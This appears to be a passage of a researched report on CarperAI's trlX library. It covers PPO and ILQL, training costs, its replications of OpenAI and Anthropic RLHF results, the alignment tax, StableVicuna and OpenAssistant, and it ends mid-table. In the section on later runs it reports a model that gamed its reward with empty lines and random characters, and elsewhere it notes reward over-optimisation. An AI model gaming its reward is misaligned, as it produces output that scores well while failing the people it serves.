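- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers and passes small batches from one group to the next.
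- Sequence parallelism divides the tokens of a text among the GPUs for parts of the computation.

According to the trlX paper's comparison of four libraries, only trlX offered all three kinds of parallelism for large-scale RLHF. TRL, CarperAI's starting point, had only a naive and much slower form of pipeline parallelism, and DeepSpeed-Chat used tensor parallelism only for generating text. Supporting all three made trlX useful to companies with big clusters, but it also meant that CarperAI had to maintain separate trainers for different software, with separate code for PPO and ILQL in each.

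### Learning without generating: ILQL

ILQL avoids most of the computation PPO requires because it never generates text during training. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues developed it at Berkeley and tested it on GPT-2 small, a model of about 124 million parameters (*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, 2022). CarperAI scaled it up to 20 billion parameters.

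The data consists of human comparisons. CarperAI assigned a reward of +1 to each response that a person chose and −1 to each one they rejected. Surprisingly, this worked better than scoring the responses with a reward model. Havrilla and colleagues suspect this was because the reward model was sometimes wrong. Their best reward model for assistant dialogue agreed with people's choices in only 72% of test comparisons. The simple labels also removed the need to train a reward model.

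ILQL then adds small extra networks, called heads, to the top of the language model. The Q head estimates, for each possible next token, the total reward that the finished text will earn if the model picks that token. The V head estimates the value of the text so far. Training repeats two adjustments over the data. It moves Q for the token that actually came next toward that token's reward plus V of the longer text, and it moves V toward a high estimate of Q, using a lopsided squared error:

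```
loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,   where u = Q − V
```

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when V is too high and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V settles at the average. With τ at 0.9, the loss is nine times as large when V is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. If people continued an opening equally often in a way worth +1 and in a way worth −1, the average would be 0, but the loss with τ at 0.9 would be smallest when V is 0.8. V therefore comes close to the value of the best continuation in the data, and is not raised by the possibility of a better one that nobody wrote.

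Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with film reviews. In their example, favourable reviews usually begin "The movie was" and unfavourable ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that learns only average outcomes will avoid "wasn't" and never write the best kind of review. ILQL can assign the high value of the best endings to the opening words, but only if the data contains enough of them.

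The last step takes place when someone uses the model. An ordinary language model proposes probabilities for the next token, and ILQL adjusts them:

```
new probability ∝ π_β(token) · exp( β · (Q − V) )
```

π_β is the language model without the adjustment, and β now sets how strongly Q counts, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Say the model gives the good and bad continuations from the example equal probability. With β at 1, the good one's share rises to 88%, because the two differ by 2 in Q and e² is about 7.4. V is the same for every candidate token and cancels out here, so its real work is in training. To stop the Q head from overrating tokens that hardly ever appear in the data, Snell and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes those estimates down.

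Standard text-generation software doesn't work with ILQL because the extra heads must run whenever the model generates text, so CarperAI had to write its own generation code for each version of trlX. Castricato, who was very hopeful about the method, remembers "some stability issues". In CarperAI's human evaluations, ILQL did slightly worse than PPO.

### What training cost, and how fast it ran

Havrilla and colleagues timed how long ILQL took to reach its maximum reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with and without LoRA. Multiplying their times by the number of GPUs gives the cost in GPU-hours:

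| Model | Minutes | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 156 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B with LoRA | 28 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 286 | 16 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B with LoRA | 58 | 16 | 15.5 |

With LoRA, the 20-billion-parameter run used about one-eleventh of the compute, and the smaller run about one-fifth. The maximum reward hardly changed for the larger model (−1.88 without LoRA, −1.89 with it) and improved slightly for the smaller one. The fivefold saving is the better measure of LoRA's effect, because not all of the elevenfold saving comes from LoRA. The larger model's LoRA run trained only the last eight layers, while the smaller model's trained all of them. The larger model's run without LoRA also had twice as many GPUs to coordinate, which usually wastes some time. Both LoRA runs used a different learning rate from the runs without LoRA, which affects how quickly a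 run reaches its peak.

For PPO, CarperAI compared trlX with DeepSpeed-Chat on OPT, a family of models from Meta. The figures are samples processed per second on each GPU:

| Model | trlX | DeepSpeed-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| OPT 30B | 0.12 (all parameters trained) | 0.14 (LoRA) |
| OPT 66B | 0.043 (half of the parameters trained) | 0.076 (LoRA) |

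DeepSpeed-Chat was faster in every row, by 5 to 7% on the two smaller models. The two larger models are not a like-for-like comparison because, according to Havrilla and colleagues, DeepSpeed-Chat trained only LoRA's small corrections, while trlX updated all of the 30-billion-parameter model and half of the larger one. trlX therefore did more work per sample, so the table probably understates its relative speed. CarperAI also didn't run DeepSpeed-Chat on these two models. It calculated the speeds from times published by Yao and colleagues, who report 4 and 7.5 hours for 131,900 samples on 64 GPUs, so differences in the machines could account for some of the gap. trlX might have caught up if both systems had used LoRA, but nobody published that test. Havrilla and colleagues call trlX "competitive", which is fair for the small models but unproven for the large ones.

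Yao and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that DeepSpeed-Chat was more than 15 times faster than existing systems, and estimated that the reinforcement learning stage for a 13-billion-parameter model would cost $290. They compared its speed with Colossal-AI and a Hugging Face setup, but not with trlX. Their examples also used a reward model of only 350 million parameters, which needs 0.7 GB at two bytes per parameter. CarperAI's usual reward model had 6 billion parameters, so a run with one that size would have cost more than $290.

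### What stayed difficult at 70 to 100 billion parameters

The trlX paper claims support for models "up to and exceeding 70 billion parameters", but its speed test stops at 66 billion and its human evaluations stop at 20 billion. The main source on larger models is Castricato's interview with Interconnects, in which he recalls tests mostly on models of about 100 billion parameters. He called the number of tricks that PPO needed at that scale "insane".

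One trick was to train the value function alone before updating the policy. The advantages depend on the value function's estimates, so if those start out arbitrary, the first updates push the policy in more or less random directions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* handles this more simply by starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, which can already score text.

Moving the model's weights between programs was a harder problem. CarperAI generated text with one program and trained with another, Megatron, and the two stored the model differently. After every update, CarperAI had to send the new weights from the trainer to the generation server quickly, or the server would keep generating text with an outdated policy. Castricato didn't think the group had ever found an efficient way to do this, and he doubted that NVIDIA had either. DeepSpeed-Chat handles the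 same problem by switching a single engine between generating and training. Lambert said in the interview that Anthropic and others with their own RLHF systems had designed their training software from the start so that a constantly changing model could also generate text. CarperAI instead combined tools that others had built mainly for training.

The GPUs were also idle much of the time. Castricato estimated that the CPUs coordinating them accounted for about 80% of the processing time. If he was right, faster GPUs would have helped very little. PPO switches between generating and training at every step, and Python code managed the switch. The group considered rewriting that code in a faster language such as Rust.

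The software also couldn't prevent runs from failing, so the group relied on stopping bad ones early. Castricato considers this the main difference between a good PPO library and a bad one. trlX could automatically launch many runs with different settings, but users still needed enough GPUs to start them all. He concluded that PPO "just doesn't make sense for random hackers", because most people don't have the infrastructure to do it well and wouldn't want to pay for it.

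## Did trlX reproduce the laboratories' results?

CarperAI reproduced the laboratories' method, and the people it asked usually preferred its PPO models to versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But it held its models to a weaker standard than OpenAI and Anthropic had used, so readers can't tell from its numbers whether it matched their results. Havrilla and colleagues claim more, calling their models the first known open-source replications of several well-known RLHF models, with win rates "comparable to the original works".

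### Summarising Reddit posts

One replication used the posts and comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a January 2023 walk-through of the replication, lists 116,722 posts for training, 6,447 for validation and 6,553 for testing. The training and validation posts add up to the 123,169 that OpenAI reported. The walk-through also lists 92,858 comparisons for training the reward model and 83,797 for checking it. OpenAI's paper mentions 64,832 comparisons plus evaluation data, so some of the comparisons in the walk-through probably come from OpenAI's evaluations. Havrilla and colleagues give slightly lower counts, 92,534 and 83,629. The difference may arise because the walk-through's code drops pairs with identical summaries or a summary of fewer than five words.

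CarperAI fine-tuned models of 440 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters on the human-written summaries. It then used its best reward model, a GPT-J, to train all four sizes with PPO. For ILQL, the offline method, it skipped supervised fine-tuning because starting from a fine-tuned model had made little difference.

Annotators read two summaries of the same post and chose one. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, they preferred the PPO model's summary to the same-size SFT model's more than 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse. Havrilla and colleagues also write that both methods had "greater than 10% win-rates" at most sizes, which presumably means ten points above an even split, since a 10% win rate would mean losing most comparisons.

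PPO slightly lowered the models' ROUGE scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. OpenAI had seen the same thing. The drop isn't a bad sign, because Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between SFT summaries, but on about 50%, no better than chance, once they had trained the model on human feedback.

Summary length is a more serious complication. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between OpenAI's feedback and SFT models, and controlling for it lowered the preference for feedback models over human-written summaries by about five points. CarperAI reported no such correction for PPO. Its ILQL result is harder to attribute to length, because the ILQL summaries were shorter than those from the SFT models and annotators still often preferred them for covering the main points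 better.

### Helpful dialogue

For the other replication, CarperAI used the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's public data. It fine-tuned models of 160 million to 20 billion parameters on the replies people chose. The best reward model, again a GPT-J, matched people's choices in 72% of test comparisons, which is respectable because people often disagree with each other on this data.

PPO then ran for 9,000 steps with 128 samples each, or about 1.15 million replies, which is close to the million that OpenAI used for summaries. CarperAI wanted more prompts than Anthropic's data provided, so it had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write requests that a user might make of an assistant. It filtered out implausible and repetitive requests, then had the same model write the replies, for up to two full turns of conversation. The resulting 120,000 or so samples apparently made up more than half of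 the 200,000 training prompts. The open replication therefore depended partly on a closed model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

Annotators preferred the PPO model's replies to the SFT model's at least 60% of the time at every model size, and ILQL also reached 60%. Havrilla and colleagues don't report how many comparisons these figures are based on. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for a 60% result would run from about 50% to 70%, so the true preference could be close to an even split. With 1,000, it would run from 57% to 63%.

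The dialogue replication also covered only half of Anthropic's project. CarperAI told its annotators to ignore harmfulness when choosing the more helpful reply, so a reply that helped with a harmful request could win. Bai and colleagues had trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and much of their paper is about how the two conflict. They found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into bad behaviour. CarperAI's human evaluation does not test whether open tools could produce an assistant that is both helpful and reasonably safe.

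### What the models had to beat

Comparing a PPO model with the SFT model it started from is a fair way to measure what reinforcement learning added. Havrilla and colleagues chose this comparison partly to show that RLHF helps small models too. But each PPO model is compared with a different SFT model, and a badly trained SFT model is easy to beat.

The size of this effect can be estimated if preferences follow the formula that reward models use, in which odds multiply. Suppose a PPO model beats its SFT model 70% of the time. If the SFT model beats human-written summaries 43% of the time, as OpenAI's larger SFT model did, the PPO model should beat them about 64% of the time. If the SFT model beats them only 20% of the time, the PPO model should do so about 37% of the time. A PPO model that beats its SFT model 70% of the time may therefore write better summaries than people do, or clearly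 worse ones.

The laboratories used opponents that stayed the same across models:

| Work | Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B, human feedback | Human-written summaries | 61% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3, prompted with examples | 71% |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's final assistant | Professional writers | About 57% |
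| Havrilla and colleagues | 6B and 20B PPO, summaries | SFT model of the same size | Over 70% |
| Havrilla and colleagues | 160M to 20B PPO, dialogue | SFT model of the same size | At least 60% |

Some of the laboratories' comparisons were also easy to win. GPT-3 had no instruction training, and Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison with professional writers. But both laboratories also ranked models of different sizes on one scale. Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the same 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' choices to compute Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

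OpenAI used a common scale to show that a small model trained on feedback could beat an SFT model ten times its size. CarperAI could have tested this by comparing its 1.4-billion-parameter PPO model with its 20-billion-parameter SFT model, but it published no such test. Its chart of summarisation win rates includes an OpenAI result "for reference", but that bar shows how often OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries. A reader who skips the caption could easily conclude that CarperAI had matched OpenAI.

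### Does SFT cause the alignment tax?

There is some reason to suspect that CarperAI's dialogue SFT models were weak opponents, because SFT had cost them a lot of ability elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax: a model becomes better at what people want from it but does worse on standard tests. Havrilla and colleagues argue that the tax comes mainly from SFT and not from reinforcement learning. To test this, they trained two models with PPO directly from the pretrained model. They scored all their dialogue models on six tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. The averages here are simple means of the six published scores:

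| Training | 6.9B: LAMBADA | 6.9B: average | 20B: LAMBADA | 20B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.564 | 0.407 | 0.720 | 0.485 |
| SFT | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.505 | 0.378 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.409 | 0.337 | 0.529 | 0.383 |
| PPO only | 0.605 | 0.419 | 0.618 | 0.468 |
| ILQL | 0.557 | 0.397 | 0.709 | 0.482 |

The results at 6.9 billion parameters fit the claim well. SFT lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 0.564 to 0.398, and PPO on top of SFT recovered very little of the loss. PPO alone raised accuracy from 0.564 to 0.605. SFT also lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 0.151 to 0.027.

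The 20-billion-parameter model fits less well. PPO lowered its LAMBADA score from 0.72 to 0.618 without any SFT, a drop about half as large as the one SFT caused elsewhere. Its TriviaQA score also fell a little, while the other four scores rose slightly. Havrilla and colleagues write that pure reinforcement learning "negligibly impacts benchmark scores", which is roughly true of the average but not of LAMBADA. They don't explain the LAMBADA drop.

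The comparison between SFT and PPO is also uneven. CarperAI used a learning rate about ten times higher for SFT than for PPO, and during PPO it trained only some of the layers and applied a KL penalty. PPO may have done less damage to test scores simply because it changed the model less. Human ratings would help show whether the PPO-only models became good assistants or just stayed close to the pretrained model, but CarperAI published no win rate for them.

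Havrilla and colleagues found that SFT on whole conversations, rather than only on the assistant's replies, made the losses worse. The two larger models lost almost nothing when trained with ILQL on conversations from the same dataset. A gentler SFT run would probably have led to smaller losses, though CarperAI didn't report one.

Other teams' results support only part of the claim. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), a paper on a different training method, reports that GPT-J's average score on a range of tests also fell after SFT. But Anthropic's small models also lost ability after RLHF, even though Bai and colleagues had used no SFT on human-written answers. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) started from models that had already gone through SFT and found a severe further loss after some PPO runs. The size of the loss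 depended on the reward, and removing parts of a carefully designed reward increased it.

The effect of model size is also puzzling. In CarperAI's experiments, SFT lowered the average score by 0.5 points at 160 million parameters, 3.7 at 1.4 billion, 7.2 at 6.9 billion and 10.7 at 20 billion. Anthropic found smaller losses in larger models. Small models' scores have less room to fall on these tests, since some start near zero, but that can't explain why Anthropic's large models improved. The safest conclusion is that CarperAI's way of doing SFT caused most of the losses in its models.

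### Repeating CarperAI's experiments

CarperAI released its code and models, which made its work much easier to repeat than the laboratories'. The paper alone is not enough to repeat the work reliably, because its main text and appendix give different values for several settings. They give two KL coefficients, 0.005 and 0.01, and the difference is large enough to matter. CarperAI scaled its rewards to a standard deviation of about 1, so at a divergence of 50 the penalty would be a quarter of a standard deviation with 0.005 and half with 0.01. According to the appendix, the coefficient matters for summaries and can be looser for dialogue, but the main text uses the same value for both.

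The batch size is 128 in the main text and 256 in the appendix, so 9,000 steps would use either 1.15 million or 2.3 million samples. The amount of training matters because CarperAI saw heavy reward over-optimisation when training ran too long, and relied on stopping early to prevent it. CarperAI doesn't explain in the paper how it decided when to stop.

The human ratings have a similar problem. According to the main text, annotators rated dialogue replies for helpfulness, harmfulness and honesty on a scale of 1 to 7, but CarperAI's written instructions told them to rate helpfulness, correctness and harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. An average of 4 would be in the middle of the first scale but slightly good on the second. Havrilla and colleagues refer readers to the appendix for these ratings and for a table of ROUGE scores, but it contains neither. Another team therefore couldn't check its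 own ratings against CarperAI's. The win rates aren't affected, because they come from direct choices between two outputs.

The walk-through also differs from the paper in how it calculates the reward. Its code subtracts the reward model's score for the human-written summary of the same post, so a reward of zero means the generated summary scored the same as the human-written one. In the paper, Havrilla and colleagues describe only the rescaling. Both descriptions could be accurate for different versions of the project. The logged training runs help clarify the difference, although CarperAI later moved reward-model training to a separate library called autocrit.

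### A closer reproduction of OpenAI's work

Three months after the trlX paper appeared at a conference, a team led by Shengyi Huang of Hugging Face published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. It claims to be the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improved with model size. CarperAI had claimed to replicate the models, so the two claims don't strictly conflict.

Huang's team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for a million samples each, as OpenAI had done, and compared their summaries with the human-written ones. The team ran every experiment with four random seeds and published the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang's team used the same rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, which makes its results easier for others to repeat.

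The team reproduced three of OpenAI's trends. Larger SFT models had higher ROUGE scores. Larger reward models predicted people's choices better, with accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%. Larger PPO models won more often against the human-written summaries, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

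GPT-3.5 judged these summaries, though, so the 80% isn't comparable with the percentages OpenAI got from people. CarperAI's own experiments suggest some caution about using models as judges. In picking the more helpful of two replies in Anthropic's data, text-davinci-003, a related model, matched people's choices at most 64% of the time. GPT-3.5 may also favour long summaries, so Huang's team compared summaries of similar length, and PPO still beat SFT at every length.

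*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* has a fixed opponent, several seeds and a check on length, while trlX has human judges and a second task. A convincing reproduction of OpenAI's result would need a fixed opponent, several seeds, a check on length and human judges, but neither project has all four.

It is harder to say which implementation details were decisive. The paper lists 25, but the only PPO detail that the team switched on and off to measure its effect was reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but it made little difference to the win rate among summaries of similar length. CarperAI had benefited from its own reward scaling, a similar but not identical technique, so what helps in one project may not help in another.

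For most of the other details, the team relied on OpenAI's code and on reasoning about what would go wrong. Some of that reasoning is strong, as in the case of dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, a model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so PPO's probability ratios are wrong from the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The team turned it off at every stage. It also shortened long posts by removing whole paragraphs from the end, as OpenAI had done, so that no post stopped mid-sentence.

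Padding can cause a less obvious failure. Texts in a batch must all have the same length, so programmers fill the short ones with a padding token, and many reuse the token that marks the end of a text. Training software that ignores padding then also ignores the real end of the text, and the SFT model never learns to stop. CarperAI's walk-through reuses the end token as padding in its reward-model code. It also trains the reward model on the scores at every token after the two summaries diverge, while Huang's team used only the score at the end token. Nobody has published a test of whether either choice affected CarperAI's results.

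### Later runs on the same tasks

No team appears to have published an exact re-run of CarperAI's experiments in 2025 or 2026, but several have trained PPO models on the same two datasets, usually as a baseline for a new method. This now takes fairly little compute. A typical run in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a modified copy of TRL, and took about five hours on four GPUs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) started from an existing SFT model and reward model for Reddit summaries instead of training its own.

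The summarisation result has held up reasonably well. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred PPO summaries to SFT summaries 70.4% of the time for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 68.4% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures are close to CarperAI's figure of just over 70%, which also came from comparing PPO with SFT summaries but used a different judge.

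*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) also used GPT-4 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, but found a smaller gain. PPO beat the human-written summaries 57.3% of the time, and SFT beat them 48.5%. By the same odds calculation, PPO would beat SFT about 59% of the time.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same project found no gain from PPO over SFT. PPO replies won 45.5% of comparisons with the replies that people had chosen, and SFT replies won 46.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with CarperAI's win rates of at least 60%. The project was promoting a rival method, so its researchers may not have tuned PPO very carefully, and it used a model as the judge, whereas CarperAI used people. Still, its results give some reason to trust CarperAI's dialogue result less than its summarisation result.

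PPO has also remained easy to get wrong. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model that quickly learned to earn high rewards by producing empty lines and random characters. More cautious settings slowed learning, and the final model was no better than before. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PPO could collapse when the software stored numbers at low precision, because the value function failed to learn. The team therefore switched to full precision.

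CarperAI's claim that RLHF helps small models may also need qualifying. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) compared SFT and PPO across five model designs and three text datasets. PPO raised the reward only when the SFT model was already fluent, with a perplexity below about 20, meaning it was less uncertain than if it were choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. A reward model scored the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have preferred. But the result fits CarperAI's own experience with pretrained dialogue models, where PPO worked at 6 and 20 billion parameters and failed at the smaller sizes.

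## Did CarperAI deliver the open model it promised?

The large open model that CarperAI announced in October 2022 almost certainly never came out. The group released smaller models instead. The best known is StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that CarperAI built on a model from Meta and trained with RLHF. StableVicuna could handle everyday requests, but its licence did not allow commercial use, even though CarperAI had named startups among the intended users of its open model.

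### The coalition's plan

CarperAI announced the model without giving a size or a date. Habib gave the figure of 70 billion parameters and wrote that the model would be trained from scratch. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* described a model at the level of GPT-3 and reported that the team was looking for volunteers.

CarperAI and Habib both used the term "chinchilla-optimal", after DeepMind's Chinchilla model. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. DeepMind found in 2022 that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. At DeepMind's ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

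A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which here comes to about 6,800 petaflop/s-days, nearly twice what GPT-3 took. A thousand A100 GPUs running at 40% of their top speed would need about eight weeks. Judging by InstructGPT, RLHF would add very little, so nearly all the compute in the coalition's plan would go into ordinary pretraining, which was not CarperAI's speciality.

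CarperAI assigned the most expensive part of the work, training the underlying model, to EleutherAI and Multi, a startup that applied language models to business automation. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop would collect the human feedback. Hugging Face would host the finished model and help with demos and evaluation tools. But Habib wrote in his post that CarperAI would train the underlying model itself, and he mentioned neither EleutherAI nor Multi.

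### Why the model probably never appeared

Hugging Face had agreed to host the model, so the obvious place to look for it is CarperAI's page there. CarperAI has 14 models on the page, which displays only the ten changed most recently. StableVicuna is the largest of those ten. The other four last changed by the end of 2022, about ten weeks after the announcement, which would have left hardly any time to train a 70-billion-parameter model, collect feedback on it and run PPO.

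The model is unlikely to have appeared somewhere else. In April 2023 Stability AI called StableVicuna the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF, which would have been an odd claim if its own laboratory had already released a model five times the size. Stability's 70-billion-parameter release that July used a base model from Meta, which suggests it still had none of its own.

The evidence about why the plan failed is circumstantial. One likely problem was too little training text. The Pile, EleutherAI's public training dataset, held only about a third of what the model needed. CarperAI's Hugging Face page has several parts of a second version, and the group was still changing one of them in March 2023. Stability had a dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens by April, according to its announcement, quoted in Willison (2023), *19th April 2023*. But it was using this dataset for models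 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones it planned had 15 and 30 billion.

Meta had also made the project less necessary. In February 2023 it gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of pretrained models with up to 65 billion parameters. Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn* noted that the leading open models now came from Meta, but all had non-commercial licences. Anyone who wanted to give startups a model therefore still had to train one. But a group that mainly wanted to study RLHF could skip months of pretraining by starting from LLaMA, as CarperAI did.

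### StableVicuna

The change log in CarperAI's *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023) dates the release to about 28 April 2023. The base was Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that other researchers had already fine-tuned for conversation. CarperAI then applied OpenAI's three stages, using data that already existed:

| Stage | Dataset | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | OpenAssistant Conversations | 161,443 messages | Volunteers |
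| SFT | GPT4All | 437,605 prompts and replies | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| SFT | Alpaca | 52,000 instructions and replies | text-davinci-003 |
| Reward model | OpenAssistant Conversations | 7,213 preferences | Volunteers |
| Reward model | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 160,800 preferences | Crowdworkers |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 348,718 preferences | Votes on Reddit |

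Stability gave these sizes. In the model card, the document that accompanies the files, CarperAI attributes the GPT4All replies to GPT-4 instead. That is probably a mistake, because the card also cites a GPT4All report with GPT-3.5-Turbo in its title. The card lists 385,000 Stanford preferences, probably because CarperAI counted the whole dataset and Stability counted only the training portion.

Most of the example replies came from OpenAI's models. OpenAssistant's data contains 69,614 assistant messages, so if CarperAI used all three SFT datasets in full, volunteers wrote only about one reply in eight. More of the reward model's data came from people, but about two thirds of its preferences came from Reddit votes. Votes reflect an answer's popularity with readers, which can differ from what a labeler would choose after comparing two replies carefully.

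Mixing such different judgments also makes the result hard to interpret. Castricato told Interconnects that he had trained several models on one preference dataset, leaving out a different random tenth each time. The models behaved differently, but he found the differences extremely hard to measure and had almost no way of telling which missing examples caused them. He also complained that people often add safety data to a mixture without looking at it and hope it works.

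CarperAI ran PPO in trlX for the last stage. The KL coefficient started at 0.1, which is 20 times the constant value in the main text of the trlX paper. The model card lists a target divergence of 6, so trlX would have raised the coefficient when the divergence was above 6 and lowered it when it was below. At a divergence of 6, the starting coefficient took 0.6 points off the reward. CarperAI didn't rescale the rewards, perhaps because it had not yet learned how much this helped.

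It is unclear how much PPO improved the chatbot. Stability compared StableVicuna with open chatbots of similar size on several benchmarks, but this can't separate the effect of PPO from that of the extra SFT data. That would require a comparison with the SFT model, which Stability's announcement doesn't describe.

CarperAI also did not test the model's safety. When it announced the coalition, it wrote that RLHF "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias. Six months later, it warned in StableVicuna's model card that LLaMA's training data could lead to toxic behaviour, and said it had not studied how its own fine-tuning affected this. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so StableVicuna may well have been safer than Vicuna, but CarperAI could not confirm this.

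Meta did not allow others to redistribute LLaMA, so CarperAI could publish only the difference between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, called a delta. If a parameter was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in StableVicuna, the file contained 0.03. Users had to apply to Meta for the original weights and then run a script that added the two together. The licences for LLaMA and the delta were both non-commercial, so a university laboratory could use the model but a startup could not build a product on it.

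Unlike CarperAI's earlier Reddit summarisers, StableVicuna was still a usable open-weights assistant, but it owed little to the coalition. Meta had done the pretraining, and the feedback came from existing public datasets, with no mention of Scale or Humanloop. The only coalition partner Stability thanked was Hugging Face, for help with the demo. Stability promised to improve the chatbot over the following weeks, but the last changes to its files, on 19 May, only adjusted settings for splitting text into tokens.

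### Stable Beluga 2 and the smaller releases

Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023, matched the promised size of 70 billion parameters, but Stability had built it on Meta's Llama 2, and there is no sign that it used RLHF. Stewart and Dixit (2024), in *Why We Invested In Synth Labs*, credit Castricato with shipping the model, but they were investing in his new company and had reason to present his record favourably.

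That month, Meta released Llama 2 Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, with downloadable weights and a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta kept its preference data private, but in the Interconnects interview Lambert put the amount at about 1.5 million samples, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in typical open projects. Even if the coalition had finished its pretraining, it would have needed a very large labelling effort to match that.

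CarperAI's other releases were more specialised. Its diff-codegen models, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, edit existing code. That December, CarperAI (2022) released a tool called CHEESE. According to its *FAQ*, CHEESE lets people rate a model's outputs while the model is training.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

StableVicuna's only human-written example replies came from OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION that asked the public to write and judge conversations. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers took part, writing in 35 languages and giving 461,292 quality ratings.

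The project divided the work into small tasks on a website. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others checked it for spam and unsuitable content. If the prompt passed and was selected by lottery, several people each wrote a reply as though they were the assistant. Others ranked the replies, and a voting method combined the rankings when volunteers disagreed. Further volunteers continued the conversation from the replies, so each prompt grew into a tree in which every path from the first message is a separate conversation. The tree could supply both example replies for SFT and preferences for a reward model.

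Writing prompts was much more popular than answering them. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt that was still in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete, with 92,365 messages in total, or about eight each. To encourage harder work, the site awarded more points for writing replies than for writing prompts, and withheld many of the points until other volunteers had judged the reply. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they received.

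The volunteers were not a balanced sample of the public. English and Spanish dominated, partly because well-known members of the Spanish machine-learning community had publicised the project, and a small number of people wrote a large share of the messages. Köpf and colleagues also identify 8,576 messages as synthetic and admit that some users may have automated their entries. But anyone can download the data and check for these problems, which is impossible with the comparisons used to train InstructGPT.

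OpenAssistant collected new human feedback, but Interconnects noted in early 2023 that the project's chat models did not yet use RLHF. CarperAI had the software and experience for RLHF but collected no feedback of its own for StableVicuna. OpenAssistant gave the StableVicuna team early access to its data, and Stability thanked it for this.

### Which parts were open?

Companies and volunteers often called a chatbot open source when outsiders could see only part of it. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) examined 15 such projects as of June 2023. It rated each one as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, covering what the project had released, how well it had documented this and how people could use it. The data and weights of the base model were rated separately from those of the RLHF stage, so releasing a fine-tuning dataset didn't improve a project's rating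 for a closed base model.

One reason for their concern was that OpenAI had withdrawn access to Codex, its code model, with three days' notice, which undermined the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. Researchers can't lose access to a downloaded model in this way, but they still need its data and training code to find out why it behaves as it does.

Liesenfeld and colleagues found that every project in the survey was far more open than ChatGPT. However, at most half of them shared their RLHF data, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. The two most open projects were OpenAssistant and one based on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration.

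The survey has since grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which gives its reasons for each rating. The comparison below draws on European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* and on the European Open Source AI Index entry for an OpenAssistant model, a version of EleutherAI's 12-billion-parameter Pythia that had gone through SFT but not RLHF:

| Part | StableVicuna | OpenAssistant's Pythia model |
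|---|---|---|
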